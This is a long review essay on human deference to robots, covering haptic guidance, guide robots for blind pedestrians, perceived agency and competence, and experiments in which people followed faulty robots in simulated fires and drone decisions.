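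Questionnaires capture only what people can report, so some researchers also measure intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect. Results with physically coupled partners conflict. According to ISIR, implicit measures like this show that people experience a virtual partner differently from a human one. But Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, found no overall difference in binding between people pressing a button jointly with a human and with a computer. They conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable a movement is.

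In *Study of the Influence of a Force Bias on a Robotic Partner*, Ndiaye, Grynszpan and colleagues (2024) added a subtle force bias to a robot's movements, which brought people's sense of control and the average forces between the partners closer to those found with a human partner. The paper focuses on those two measures, not on whose choice won, so it does not show that the bias made anyone more deferential. It suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence of who is making the decisions.

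### Persuaded or pulled

Suppose a handler leans left, her robot pulls right, and they both go right. She has deferred to the robot if she decided it was probably right, or if she still disagreed but went along because the disagreement wasn't worth a struggle. She has not deferred if the robot dragged her.

The stiffness of the connection affects which of these is likely. In Ivanova and colleagues' experiment, the motor twisted the wrist with a torque of

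τ = κ × (partner's angle − participant's angle)

where κ is the stiffness. For a gap of 10 degrees, the lowest setting gave about 0.05 newton-metres and the highest about 3. Ten centimetres from the wrist, that is like hanging 50 grams or 3 kilograms on the hand. The same disagreement could therefore produce a faint hint or a heavy pull.

People can resist a moderate push when they know where they want to go. Participants in Endo and colleagues' study missed the correct target in 2.7 percent of trials. Even if every miss came from the third of trials in which the push was wrong, they reached the correct target in about 92 percent of those trials. They could see the right target plainly, so the push gave them no reason to change their minds. A blind handler who hears an ambiguous rumble at a kerb has much less evidence to weigh against a push.

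People's movements after letting go can help show whether they were persuaded or merely pulled. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, pairs whose members planned an arm movement differently practised it while mechanically connected. When one plan was simpler, the partner with that plan tended to lead. The practice also influenced how the partners moved once disconnected, so the changes were not just the immediate result of a pull. But people could have formed a new motor habit without changing their minds about what was best. By contrast, changing the virtual partner's thresholds had no lasting effect on how far people dominated it.

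A clearer test would record a person's choice before contact, let the robot try to guide her, and then ask her to choose again after she lets go of the handle. Pezzulo and colleagues recorded the first choice but did not report a private answer after the pair had decided.

Touch can also influence people's choices without physically guiding them. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, Ren and Belpaeme (2024) had 38 people play the balloon game that Hanoch and colleagues used, while a small humanoid robot urged them to take more risk. Participants took more risk when they also touched the robot, for example by shaking its hand or holding it on their laps. Touching a plastic box had no effect on 36 other people, which the researchers take as evidence that the robot's touch had a social influence. The box was an imperfect control because its encouragement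 appeared as text on a screen, while the robot spoke.

### Guide robots at the kerb

Unlike the choice between left and right, the choice between going and waiting is asymmetrical, because someone who wants to wait makes no first movement. A rule that lets the first to move decide would therefore favour whoever steps off the kerb. A guide robot with the virtual partner's rules would follow its handler into the road if she moved first. If it resisted, it would give up after a fifth of a second of light pressure.

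Intelligent disobedience requires the robot to keep refusing when the handler urges it forward. The asymmetry between "go" and "wait" supports this at the kerb, but not in the middle of the road, where standing still may be more dangerous than walking on. Linked pairs in Pezzulo and colleagues' experiment took 2.9 seconds to settle a disagreement, about as long as an adult takes to cross a lane, so a handler and robot would do better to settle theirs before leaving the kerb.

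A robot that refuses by standing still leaves the handler free to let go and walk on, but she would then be at a road without her guide. Overruling a robot can therefore put her at risk even when it uses no force.

A handler cannot tell from a still handle why her robot has stopped, but speech could explain it. The robot in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time? (2026)* announced when an obstacle had made it stop. Over three weeks, six blind participants chose between asking people in their way to move and pressing a button to make the robot ask. They could also seek help themselves or leave that to the robot, and they made a similar choice when they reached a queue.

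These participants chose which tasks to give the robot, and that is delegation, not necessarily deference. Asking a robot to say "excuse me" also carries little risk, whereas a handler who lets it decide whether to cross a road is relying on its judgement for her own safety. She may change her mind as a car approaches.

*From Woofs to Words (2026)* tested whether spoken descriptions of the surroundings and planned route would improve a robot's guidance for seven legally blind people. The robot led them to a conference room, but a hidden operator controlled its movements for safety. The study can therefore show how people respond to these descriptions, but not whether they should trust the robot's judgement.

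In *WanderGuide (2025)*, blind people explored a building with a robot. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots (2025)* tested quieter walking and stair-climbing in a laboratory with a staircase and a ramp. In *Navigation beyond Wayfinding (2026)*, nine blind or visually impaired people aged 50 to 75 compared a robot against a white cane and a guide dog in everyday interactions with their surroundings.

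*GuideNav (2025)* used tests closer to the way schools assess guide dogs. Three experienced guide-dog handlers used the robot in a field study. A blindfolded trainer then took it round a standard guide-dog evaluation course while another trainer assessed it. A trainer knows what a good guide should do, so she may notice a bad decision that an ordinary user would miss.

The largest trials were of AI Suitcase, a wheeled navigation robot that more than 2,200 people tried in a museum and outdoors. About a quarter of them were blind or had low vision. *GuideTWSI (2026)* describes these trials. The paper presents images for teaching robots to recognise the raised paving that warns blind pedestrians of hazards, and it also describes RDog, a four-legged robot that guides people by force and voice. Users travelled faster and had fewer collisions with RDog than with an ordinary or electronic cane.

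None of these studies provides evidence from live traffic on whether blind people can safely follow a robot's decision to cross, or whether they accept its refusal to cross. Some users may have walked near traffic in the outdoor trials, but that would not test a crossing decision. *GuideTWSI* concludes that robots' ability to make safety-critical decisions, such as stopping at a sudden drop, needs more work.

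On a closed road, researchers could test how handlers respond when the robot refuses to cross, without exposing anyone to moving cars. Recorded traffic could make some crossings sound unsafe, and the robot could refuse on only some trials. Before each crossing, the handler would say whether she would go. If she said yes and the robot refused, staying with it would count as deference, provided that she could easily let go and a sighted guide was there to help if she did.

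## How perceived agency, intelligence and human-likeness affect deference

Most of the evidence suggests that people follow a robot simply because they expect it to be good at the task. A blind handler who stays at the kerb when her robot refuses to cross, for example, may believe that it has detected a car she cannot hear. A popular alternative explanation is that people follow robots because they see a mind in them. If that were right, a robot with a face and a name should get more deference than a plain box that is just as reliable.

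### What people can believe about a robot

Perceived agency is the degree to which people believe a robot can plan, decide and act by itself. Perceived experience is the degree to which they believe it can feel. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2007 that people judge minds on these two dimensions. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) write that people usually credit adults with both, children with some experience but limited agency, and machines with some agency but almost no experience. For example, a driverless taxi seems to decide when to pull out, but few passengers would worry that hard braking hurts it.

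Perceived intelligence is how capable people think a robot is of knowing and reasoning about things. It can be high when perceived agency is low, as with a chess program that does nothing until somebody makes a move. Human-likeness is a robot's resemblance to a person in looks, voice or manner. An object without a mind, such as a shop mannequin, can still be very human-like.

Expected competence is how often a person expects the robot to be right about the task at hand, which is narrower than perceived agency, intelligence or human-likeness. Someone might think a delivery robot is good at finding addresses but bad at judging gaps in traffic. However, the Godspeed questionnaire, a common measure of perceived intelligence, has people rate a robot from "incompetent" to "competent", among other word pairs. A high score could therefore mean that they think the robot is intelligent or only that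 they expect it to perform well.

### Sending money to a bot

Oudah and colleagues tested whether perceived agency and perceived experience have different effects. Participants played two games for money with partners they believed were robots. In the dictator game, the participant received some money and chose how much to give the robot, which could do nothing in return. In the trust game, the researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the robot then decided how much to give back.

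If she starts with an amount E, sends x, and expects the bot to return a share s of the tripled sum, she can expect to finish with

E − x + 3sx = E + x(3s − 1)

Sending money pays only if s is more than a third. How much she sends therefore depends largely on whether she expects the bot to return more than that, though some people may also send money out of generosity.

In late 2021, 730 people in the United States played a dictator game and a trust game online with six bots. Each bot's picture showed a face, ranging from mechanical to human. Bots whose pictures people rated higher on experience received more in the dictator game, and those rated higher on agency received more in the trust game.

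The large sample provides weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the reported statistics match lines fitted to six points, one average for each picture. Six pictures are too few to separate the effect of agency from the effects of a face's other features. Ratings of agency also had a correlation of 0.90 with ratings of how pleasant the faces were, so people may have sent more money to the faces they liked.

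Oudah and colleagues recognised that something like attractiveness could explain the results, so in March 2024 they ran another experiment with 150 new participants and changed the robot's description instead of its face. Participants read that the robot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan actions and exercise self-control. They gave more in the dictator game when told the robot could feel pain, whether or not they were told it could plan. They sent more in the trust game when told it could plan, regardless of what they were told about pain. The researchers used two of the earlier pictures, and which one people saw made no significant difference.

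This is much better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the descriptions. It is less clear whether the extra trust came from perceived agency or from expected competence. The description raised both, since a bot that cannot plan or control itself cannot reliably decide to return a fair share.

The trust game also differs from a road because the player has to guess whether the bot will return coins it could keep, whereas a pedestrian beside a delivery robot needs to know whether it has detected the van. The player has no earlier judgement for the bot to override, so she cannot defer to it in the sense used here, and she can lose only her stake.

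The dictator game may be more relevant to pavements. If people are kinder to robots that seem able to feel, they may also be more willing to step aside for one with sad eyes, though out of kindness rather than deference to its judgement. None of these experiments required participants to move out of a robot's way.

### Switching to a robot's answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to measuring deference, although their setting was a simulated drone war. Participants saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each. Each image carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they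 had been right. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its answers were random.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases when the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 percent. When the robot agreed, they changed their answer in only 1.2 and 2.2 percent of cases. Participants had already given an answer before they heard from the robot, so nearly all these reversals count as deference.

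Few of them gave up a firm conviction. In the laboratory, people who switched had put their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who kept their answer had put it at 66. They also retained some ability to tell good answers from bad. If a is the share of first answers that were right and s is the share that people reversed, and if they reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement should be

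a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

With the laboratory figures, a = 0.721 and s = 0.583, the formula gives about 46 percent. Participants' actual accuracy was 53.8 percent, because they switched more often when they had been wrong. Online, the formula gives 45 percent, but Holbrook and colleagues report 41.3 percent. This lower figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that online participants also switched less often when they had been right.

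An attentive participant had little chance of noticing that the robot was guessing. It agreed with people half the time, or in 6 of 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have agreed with a person who was right 72 percent of the time in about 8 rounds on average, but by chance it would have agreed in 6 or fewer in about one session in six.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often when it disagreed. Online participants also rated the robot's ability to do the task and their own, giving the robot 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. The higher they rated the robot relative to themselves, the more often they reversed their answers. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not merely to conform.

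That is the most likely interpretation, but ratings support a weaker causal claim than an experiment that manipulated participants' beliefs about the robot would. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so someone who had just switched five times might have rated the robot highly to make sense of her behaviour. Distrusting their memory or liking gadgets could also lead people both to switch and to give high ratings. Random assignment rules out these explanations because it makes the groups alike on average before the experiment begins. For example, the researchers could have told half the participants that the robot was right in 95 percent of earlier sessions and the other half that it was right in 60 percent.

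Holbrook and colleagues randomly varied the robot's body. In the laboratory, people reversed their judgements at similar rates whether a life-sized humanoid stood in the room or an animated one appeared on a screen. Online, people switched in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid, 68.9 percent with a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1 percent with a similar machine that showed its answers as text. Speech may have made people slightly more likely to switch, but a human shape did not. Ratings of intelligence did not differ significantly between any two of these robots, so the experiment cannot show how seeming more intelligent would affect deference.

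### Reading a robot's gesture

Before people can weigh a robot's judgement, they have to recognise that its movement means something. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, tested this with pointing. They showed 106 students videos of a human hand, a five-fingered robot hand or a three-fingered gripper, which pointed at one of two boxes and then disappeared. Three seconds later, a toy wand popped out of one of the boxes. It came out of the other box half the time, so the pointing did not predict where the wand would appear.

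An eye tracker recorded where people looked during the three seconds.

| Hand in the video | Time looking at the box it had pointed to | Time looking at the other box | Rated human-likeness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 496 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds | 3.08 |
| Five-fingered robot | 359 milliseconds | 209 milliseconds | 2.13 |
| Three-fingered gripper | 435 milliseconds | 359 milliseconds | 2.13 |

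People looked significantly longer at the indicated box when they saw the human or five-fingered hand, but not when they saw the gripper. Merwin and colleagues infer that people did not treat the gripper's movement as communication. But people who saw the gripper still looked longer at the box it had indicated, and the difference was about half as large as in the other groups, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

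People rated the two robot hands as equally human-like, so perceived human-likeness cannot explain the difference between them. The gripper's gesture may instead have been harder to read. The five-fingered hand extended an index finger, while the gripper could only turn its whole body towards a box.

People's stated trust in a hand was unrelated to how far their eyes followed it. Higher trust went with higher ratings of intelligence and likability, and human-likeness did not help predict trust once the analysis included those two. These are again measured ratings, with the same limits as Holbrook's. People also risk nothing and overrule nobody's judgement by glancing at a box, so the eye movements show whether they followed a cue, not whether they deferred to it. A similar problem could arise at a kerb if a delivery robot edges forward to get a better view and a pedestrian mistakes the movement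 for a decision to cross.

### Beliefs about accuracy

The best evidence about expected competence comes from Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. They ran seven online experiments, with 52 to 113 people in each analysis, and kept the behaviour the same while changing whether it was labelled as a human's or a machine's.

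In most of the experiments, participants watched a person or a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and estimated how confident the decision-maker was. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated a robot's confidence at 54 on average and a person's at 46. The gap persisted when the only difference was whether the text described the decision-maker as a person or a computer algorithm. It was smaller (63 and 59) when the task was to pick the more or less populous of two countries, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

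The task mattered more than it should have if people simply saw machines as more confident. Colombatto and Fleming thought that people expect machines to be better at detecting patterns but not at reading faces. To test whether such expectations affect how confident a machine seems, they had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. Both algorithms were then right 65 percent of the time, but people still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1) and more trustworthy. Both were algorithms without faces, so a difference in human-likeness cannot explain these ratings.

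The first experiment found a gap of about 8.5 points between robot and person, and the effect of the earlier record was less than half that. Seeing 44 decisions by each algorithm probably changes people's expectations less than a lifetime of ideas about computers does.

Another of the experiments tested whether people follow a machine's advice, as distinct from attributing confidence to it. In it, 52 people chose an image, saw a choice that supposedly came from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. The odds that they would switch were about four times as high when the advice was labelled as the algorithm's. How often they switched is uncertain. The paper reports that they did so in 29.5 percent of disagreements, which is hard to reconcile with the averages from its statistical model, which correspond to about 87 percent for the algorithm and 61 percent for the person.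 The direction of the effect agrees with Zonca and colleagues' results for a supposed robot.

### Authority, presence and height

Robots have less influence than people in some other experiments, particularly those in which the robot asks for something. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, had people practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave feedback. The first four times a participant asked to move on to a test, which did not exist, the coach urged her to keep practising. The researchers measured how long people practised between their first request and their fifth.

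The coach was either a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a disc-shaped Roomba with a new shell and a camera. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, Nao scores 46 and the Roomba less than 1. The 60 participants in the first study kept practising for about 22 minutes with the woman and about 10 with either robot. In the second study, 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy practised for 28 minutes with another woman, 9 with Nao, 11 with the Roomba and 8 with Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The differences between the robots were not significant.

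Participants therefore did not comply detectably more with the more human-like robots, although each group had only about 20 to 27 people and all the robots spoke with the same synthetic voice. The human coaches' advantage does not seem to come from competence, since every kind of coach gave the same scripted feedback and participants' practice scores had indicated that they were good enough to pass. Participants may have found it more awkward to refuse a woman sitting beside them, which would be normative influence. Some also complained that the coaches' feedback was unhelpful, which Haring and colleagues suggest damaged the robots' authority more than the humans'.

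A coach's physical presence had a weak effect. In the first study, people practised for almost 16 minutes on average when the coach was in the room and 12 when it appeared by live video. The difference was just short of significant (p = 0.054), and just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand. Holbrook found similar results for physical and projected robots, so there is little reason to think that presence matters much for deference. However, nobody in either experiment was in a space where the robot could hit them.

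Telling people that a robot is in charge may even make them less likely to defer to it. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment that Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto published in 2021. The 32 participants answered a puzzle or memory task, heard a suggestion from the humanoid robot Pepper, and then gave a final answer. Pepper ran the session by itself for half of them, while Saunderson ran it for the rest and introduced Pepper as a helper.

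The robot helper was about 60 percent persuasive with both men and women. When the robot was in charge, it persuaded about 25 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women. Saunderson suggests that people did not accept a robot as a legitimate authority. But putting the robot in charge also took the human experimenter out of the room, and most people looked uneasy when they found only a robot there. The difference between men and women comes from 16 people, too few to support any conclusion about male pride.

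*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) found that students answered more questions for a shorter robot than for a taller one. The robot, a wheeled table carrying a tablet, approached 44 students who were waiting for course credit after what they thought was the end of an experiment, and invited them to answer 300 questions. Those who met a 95-centimetre table answered 133 on average, compared with 81 for those who met a 132-centimetre one. Because taller people tend to be more persuasive, Faber and colleagues conclude that rules from human psychology do not carry over to robots.

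The result is borderline (p = 0.05), and about as many people picked up the tablet with the short table (17 of 22) as with the tall one (15 of 22). People rated the two tables as about equally competent but felt less discomfort with the short one. People can answer a robot's questions as a favour without accepting its judgement, so comfort can increase compliance without increasing deference. A knee-high delivery robot that asks people to move may benefit from being small, but this result doesn't show whether they would follow it across a road.

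### Cars with names and voices

Cars don't look much like people, but makers can give them names, voices and faces. In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley compared three cars in a driving simulator. The first was an ordinary car, the second controlled its own steering and speed, and the third did the same but also had a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the automated car to perform more competently when it had these human-like features.

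So human-likeness may sometimes increase trust by making a machine seem more competent. The experiment added the name, gender and voice together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It also studied people inside the car, who can listen to it throughout a journey, whereas a pedestrian sees the car from outside for a few seconds and usually never learns its name. Bonneviot and colleagues surveyed people about imagined situations and found them about as willing to cross after a warning from a virtual driver as after one from plain bands of lights.

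### Whether a mind is what people follow

The claim that people defer to robots because they see a mind in them needs several steps:

1. People perceive a mind in the robot.
2. They therefore take its movement to be a judgement about the situation.
3. They think this judgement is better than their own.
4. So they act on it against their own judgement.

People do seem to perceive at least a little mind in robots, mostly as agency. This plausibly leads them to interpret a robot's movement as a judgement, which they wouldn't do with a rolling barrel. But they can believe that a robot makes judgements without believing that its judgement is better than their own. An adult knows that a six-year-old can feel and make decisions, but would not follow her into traffic. To defer, the adult must also expect the other party to be competent enough to know more than they do.

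People can also defer to things they don't think have minds. Someone who smells no smoke may still leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, because she thinks the alarm detects smoke better than she does. A defender of the mind account could reply that people treat robots differently from alarms, and the experiments give some idea of whether they do.

| What changes | If people respond to a mind | If people respond to expected competence | What researchers found |
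|---|---|---|---|
| A description says that the robot can feel pain | They may trust it more | No change | Oudah and colleagues found that trust-game transfers depended on described agency, whether or not the robot could feel |
| The same behaviour carries a human or a machine label | They follow the human more | They follow whichever they expect to be better | Colombatto and Fleming found more switching to the algorithm in a visual task |
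| The robot looks more human | They follow it more | Little change | Holbrook and colleagues found differences of under 4 percentage points, and Haring and colleagues found none between robots |
| An algorithm has a better record | No change | They follow it more | Colombatto and Fleming found more attributed confidence and trust, but did not measure following |

The results favour expected competence as the explanation for deference, at least for tasks in which people want the right answer. They are not conclusive, because the only experiment that varied an algorithm's record did not measure deference. Expected competence also does not explain why people practised twice as long for a human coach, or why more participants in the Korean jaywalking video study said they would follow human companions than robots. In those cases people may have cared what the coach or companions thought of them,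 and a robot that seemed to have more of a mind might well gain that kind of influence.

Perceived agency can matter in another way. A robot's movement is evidence about the traffic only if the robot chose it by monitoring the traffic. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is a probability m that it did, and that otherwise its movement has nothing to do with the traffic and is right half the time. If r is the robot's reliability when it does monitor the traffic, she should treat its movement as having a reliability of

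m × r + (1 − m) / 2

With r = 0.99 and m = 1, the robot's "go" multiplies the odds that crossing is safe by 99. If m falls to 0.8, the reliability she should assume falls to about 0.89, and the multiplier falls to about 8. So a modest doubt about whether the robot is deciding for itself removes most of the reason to follow it, however accurate its sensors are. This calculation doesn't depend on the robot looking human or feeling anything.

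An experiment at a simulated kerb could separate the effects of perceived agency and perceived accuracy. Researchers would tell some participants that the robot decides by itself and others that a person is driving it. Within each group, they would tell half that the robot chooses correctly at 95 percent of crossings and half that it does so at 70 percent. Each participant would say whether they would cross, see the robot go or wait, and then cross or wait themselves. If perceived agency itself increases deference, participants should follow the robot more often when told that it decides by itself, even when the stated accuracy is the same.

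## Reliability, visible errors and following a robot in danger

Researchers can tell people in an experiment how accurate a robot is, but people on a street have to judge from the few choices they see it make. A visible mistake ought to make them less willing to follow it. People in a laboratory sorting task did learn to disregard a robot that was often wrong, but people in simulated fires followed robots that had lost their way minutes earlier.

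### Actual, observed and believed reliability

A robot's actual reliability is the r in the earlier calculations. Its observed reliability is the share of its choices that a person has seen turn out right. Its believed reliability is how often she thinks it is right, and she acts on this belief.

People's belief in a robot's competence can differ greatly from its actual reliability. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, online participants believed the robot was competent although they had not observed how reliable it was, and its actual reliability was no better than chance.

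Suppose that before a pedestrian has seen a robot do anything, she expects it to be right a share q of the time, and that she holds this expectation as firmly as if she had already watched N of its choices. She then watches n choices, of which a share o are right. If she gives every choice equal weight, she ends up with

believed reliability = (N × q + n × o) / (N + n)

Suppose q is 0.95 and the robot takes two wrong turns out of ten, so o is 0.8. Her estimate of the robot's reliability falls to about 0.88 if her prior expectation counts as much as 10 observed choices, but only to about 0.94 if it counts as much as 100. Someone with firm expectations of machines can therefore take full account of a robot's errors and still think it nearly always right.

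### Learning from a robot's record

People learn a robot's reliability quite well when they see many of its choices and find out each time whether it was right. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026) seated 49 people opposite the humanoid robot iCub at the Italian Institute of Technology. In each of 120 rounds, the participant took a blue or yellow cube. A screen then showed two bars, each part blue and part yellow, and the participant had to drop the cube into the container beside the bar with more of the cube's colour. She had to wait nearly five seconds before moving, during which she could study the bars while iCub looked down, looked at her, and then turned its head and eyes towards one of the containers. After each round, a message showed whether she had chosen correctly.

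For 24 of the participants, iCub looked at the correct container in 80 percent of rounds. For the other 25, it did so in 50 percent of rounds, so its gaze gave them no useful information. The two bars differed by at most 4 percentage points in the hard rounds and by at least 5 in the easy rounds.

| Robot and difficulty | Errors when the robot looked the right way | Errors when it looked the wrong way |
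|---|---|---|
| Right 80 percent of the time, hard rounds | 16 percent | 31 percent |
| Right 50 percent of the time, hard rounds | 20 percent | 22 percent |
| Right 80 percent of the time, easy rounds | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| Right 50 percent of the time, easy rounds | 4 percent | 5 percent |

The robot's gaze made a significant difference only in the first row. People used it when it had a good record and they could not easily see the answer for themselves. Perez-Osorio and colleagues call the 31 percent a cost of reliance, because the gaze could mislead only people who gave it weight.

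The group with the worthless robot gives a rough idea of how people did without help, which was to get 21 percent of hard rounds wrong. On that baseline, the reliable robot corrected about a quarter of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about an eighth of those that would have been right. It was right four times as often as it was wrong, and yet the reliable group's error rate over all the hard rounds was

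0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 31 = 19 percent

which is hardly better than 21. The gain was small because participants were already right in about 79 percent of the hard rounds, so iCub was no better a judge than they were.

The researchers did not ask people for an answer before the robot turned its head, so nobody can tell which choices were deference. Many people probably had no firm view in the hard rounds. The comparison between the groups still shows that the robot's record changed what people did, since the faces, movements and bars stayed the same.

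This is good calibration, but the task made it easy. Someone keeping a perfect tally would typically need only about 16 rounds to be fairly sure (odds of 20 to 1) whether the robot was right 80 or 50 percent of the time. Telling a good robot from an excellent one takes far longer, as the car's light example showed.

### A guide robot that had lost its way

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a Georgia Tech team led by Paul Robinette described an experiment in which a robot guided people badly before they faced what looked like a fire. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (2016).

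Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Schneier (2016) recounts in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that the robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

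While the volunteers were reading, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that when people opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke with its sign lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although a nearby doorway had exit signs over it.

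| What the robot did | What people did |
|---|---|
| Guided them well beforehand, then pointed to the back exit | All 13 followed it |
| Guided them badly beforehand, then pointed to the back exit | All 13 followed it |
| Spun in place while an experimenter told them it was broken | They still followed it once the alarm sounded |
| Pointed into a dark room with no visible exit | Most did not leave the way they had come in |

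The last two rows come from small exploratory tests, with at most 16 of the 42 volunteers remaining. In the dark-room test, a desk or couch stood in the way. Fast Company's *The Biggest Problem With Robots Is That We Trust Them* reports that some people tried to squeeze past it, while others stayed beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them.

In the first two rows, everyone in both groups followed the robot, but this does not rule out an effect of errors. If a bad tour had lowered the true rate of following from 100 to 90 percent, there would still have been about a one in four chance that all 13 people in that group followed.

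It is also unclear how far those 26 people were wrong to follow the robot. The back exit was real, and an evacuee might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knows which exits are safe. A robot's failure to find a conference room shows that it is bad at finding rooms, but is weaker evidence that it lacks information about the fire. The dark room is much better evidence of overtrust, because people there could see that the robot's choice was poor and knew a way out, but this part of the experiment had the fewest people.

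Alan Wagner, a senior member of the team, took the results to mean that people think robots know more about the world than they do. In the formula above, people would then start with a high q and a large N. That could explain why the robot's two circles in a corridor made no difference. It seems less able to explain why people followed a robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) cites a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12 percent of evacuees followed the robot. Unlike people who first meet a robot as they hurry out of a building, the volunteers at Georgia Tech had already spent time with their robot, and the researchers had asked them to follow it.

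### The same kind of fire in virtual reality

Researchers cannot expose participants to a real building fire, and even artificial smoke is hard to stage for hundreds of people. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) therefore moved their experiments to virtual reality headsets. People wearing headsets may not behave as they would in a real corridor.

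*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by repeating an earlier physical evacuation in a virtual copy of its setting. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which stops a team from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. In both versions, a robot led people to a place where they read an article. An alarm then went off, and the robot tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit even though nearer and familiar ones were available. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot matched closely across the two versions. Models of movement built from the virtual data also predicted evacuees' paths in the physical building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres.

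This is reassuring about headsets, but it does not show that people would behave the same way in a real fire, because those in the physical building were in no danger either. If participants in both versions followed the robot partly because they knew that no experimenter would let them burn, the results would match but still be misleading. For this reason, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm* argues that researchers need trials with real robots working as they would in a real emergency.

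Real evacuations also show that people do not always leave quickly. According to the same review, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993.

### A robot that admitted its mistakes

The largest of these experiments appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in 2026. Colin Holbrook, who led the drone experiments, and Tyler Marghetis of the University of California, Merced, put 298 students in virtual reality with a robot that showed them round a building. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that the robot twice lost its way and admitted its mistake before the emergency began.

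The Korean journalist 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes how the researchers made the danger convincing. The virtual laboratory copied the real one down to a red stapler on the desk. In the simulated fire, a device round the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air. Other participants experienced a simulated shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass. In both scenarios, the robot then announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, past safe exits or hiding places and towards the flames or gunfire.

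The Russian newspaper Подмосковье сегодня reports in *За роботом хоть в огонь* that 59 percent of the students who received this dangerous guidance followed the robot. The share was 69 percent for a humanoid robot that gestured a lot and 46 to 49 percent for a less human-like machine.

These numbers are consistent if about half the students met the humanoid, since 59 is the average of 69 and 49. The 20-point gap between the robots is also too large to put down to chance, because its margin of error would be about 15 points even if only half of the 298 students received dangerous guidance.

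Unlike the results of the drone experiments, this gap suggests that a robot's human-likeness matters. But the humanoid in the fire differed from the box in its gestures as well as its body, and a beckoning arm is easier to notice and understand in a crisis than a box that rolls away. To tell whether the body or the gestures mattered, an experiment would need a humanoid that kept its arms still and a box with an arm.

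Students who liked the robot were more likely to follow it. Their ratings of its intelligence, which were linked to deference in the drone task, mattered less. One possible reason is that the drone task was a puzzle, for which a clever partner is useful, while frightened people look for company. The Merced researchers similarly think that extreme stress narrows what people notice and consider and makes them want to rely on others, which is dangerous when the companion is a fallible machine. As in the drone task, ratings alone cannot prove this.

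When the robot lost power, every participant fled or hid at once. This result is more informative because it shows roughly how people behave without guidance. If these participants were a separate group chosen at random, all of the 59 percent who walked towards the danger did so because of the robot. If the robot instead shut down after people had followed it some way, they may have escaped partly because the fire had become more obvious.

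In an interview with UC Merced, Holbrook describes another experiment in which more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. Waiting is dangerous in a burning building but usually safe at a kerb, so obeying the same instruction would do much less harm there.

### Errors that cost a robot its influence

Mistakes did reduce a robot's influence in an experiment without an emergency. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, describe their study, published in *Science Robotics*, in which 50 people talked and made decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.

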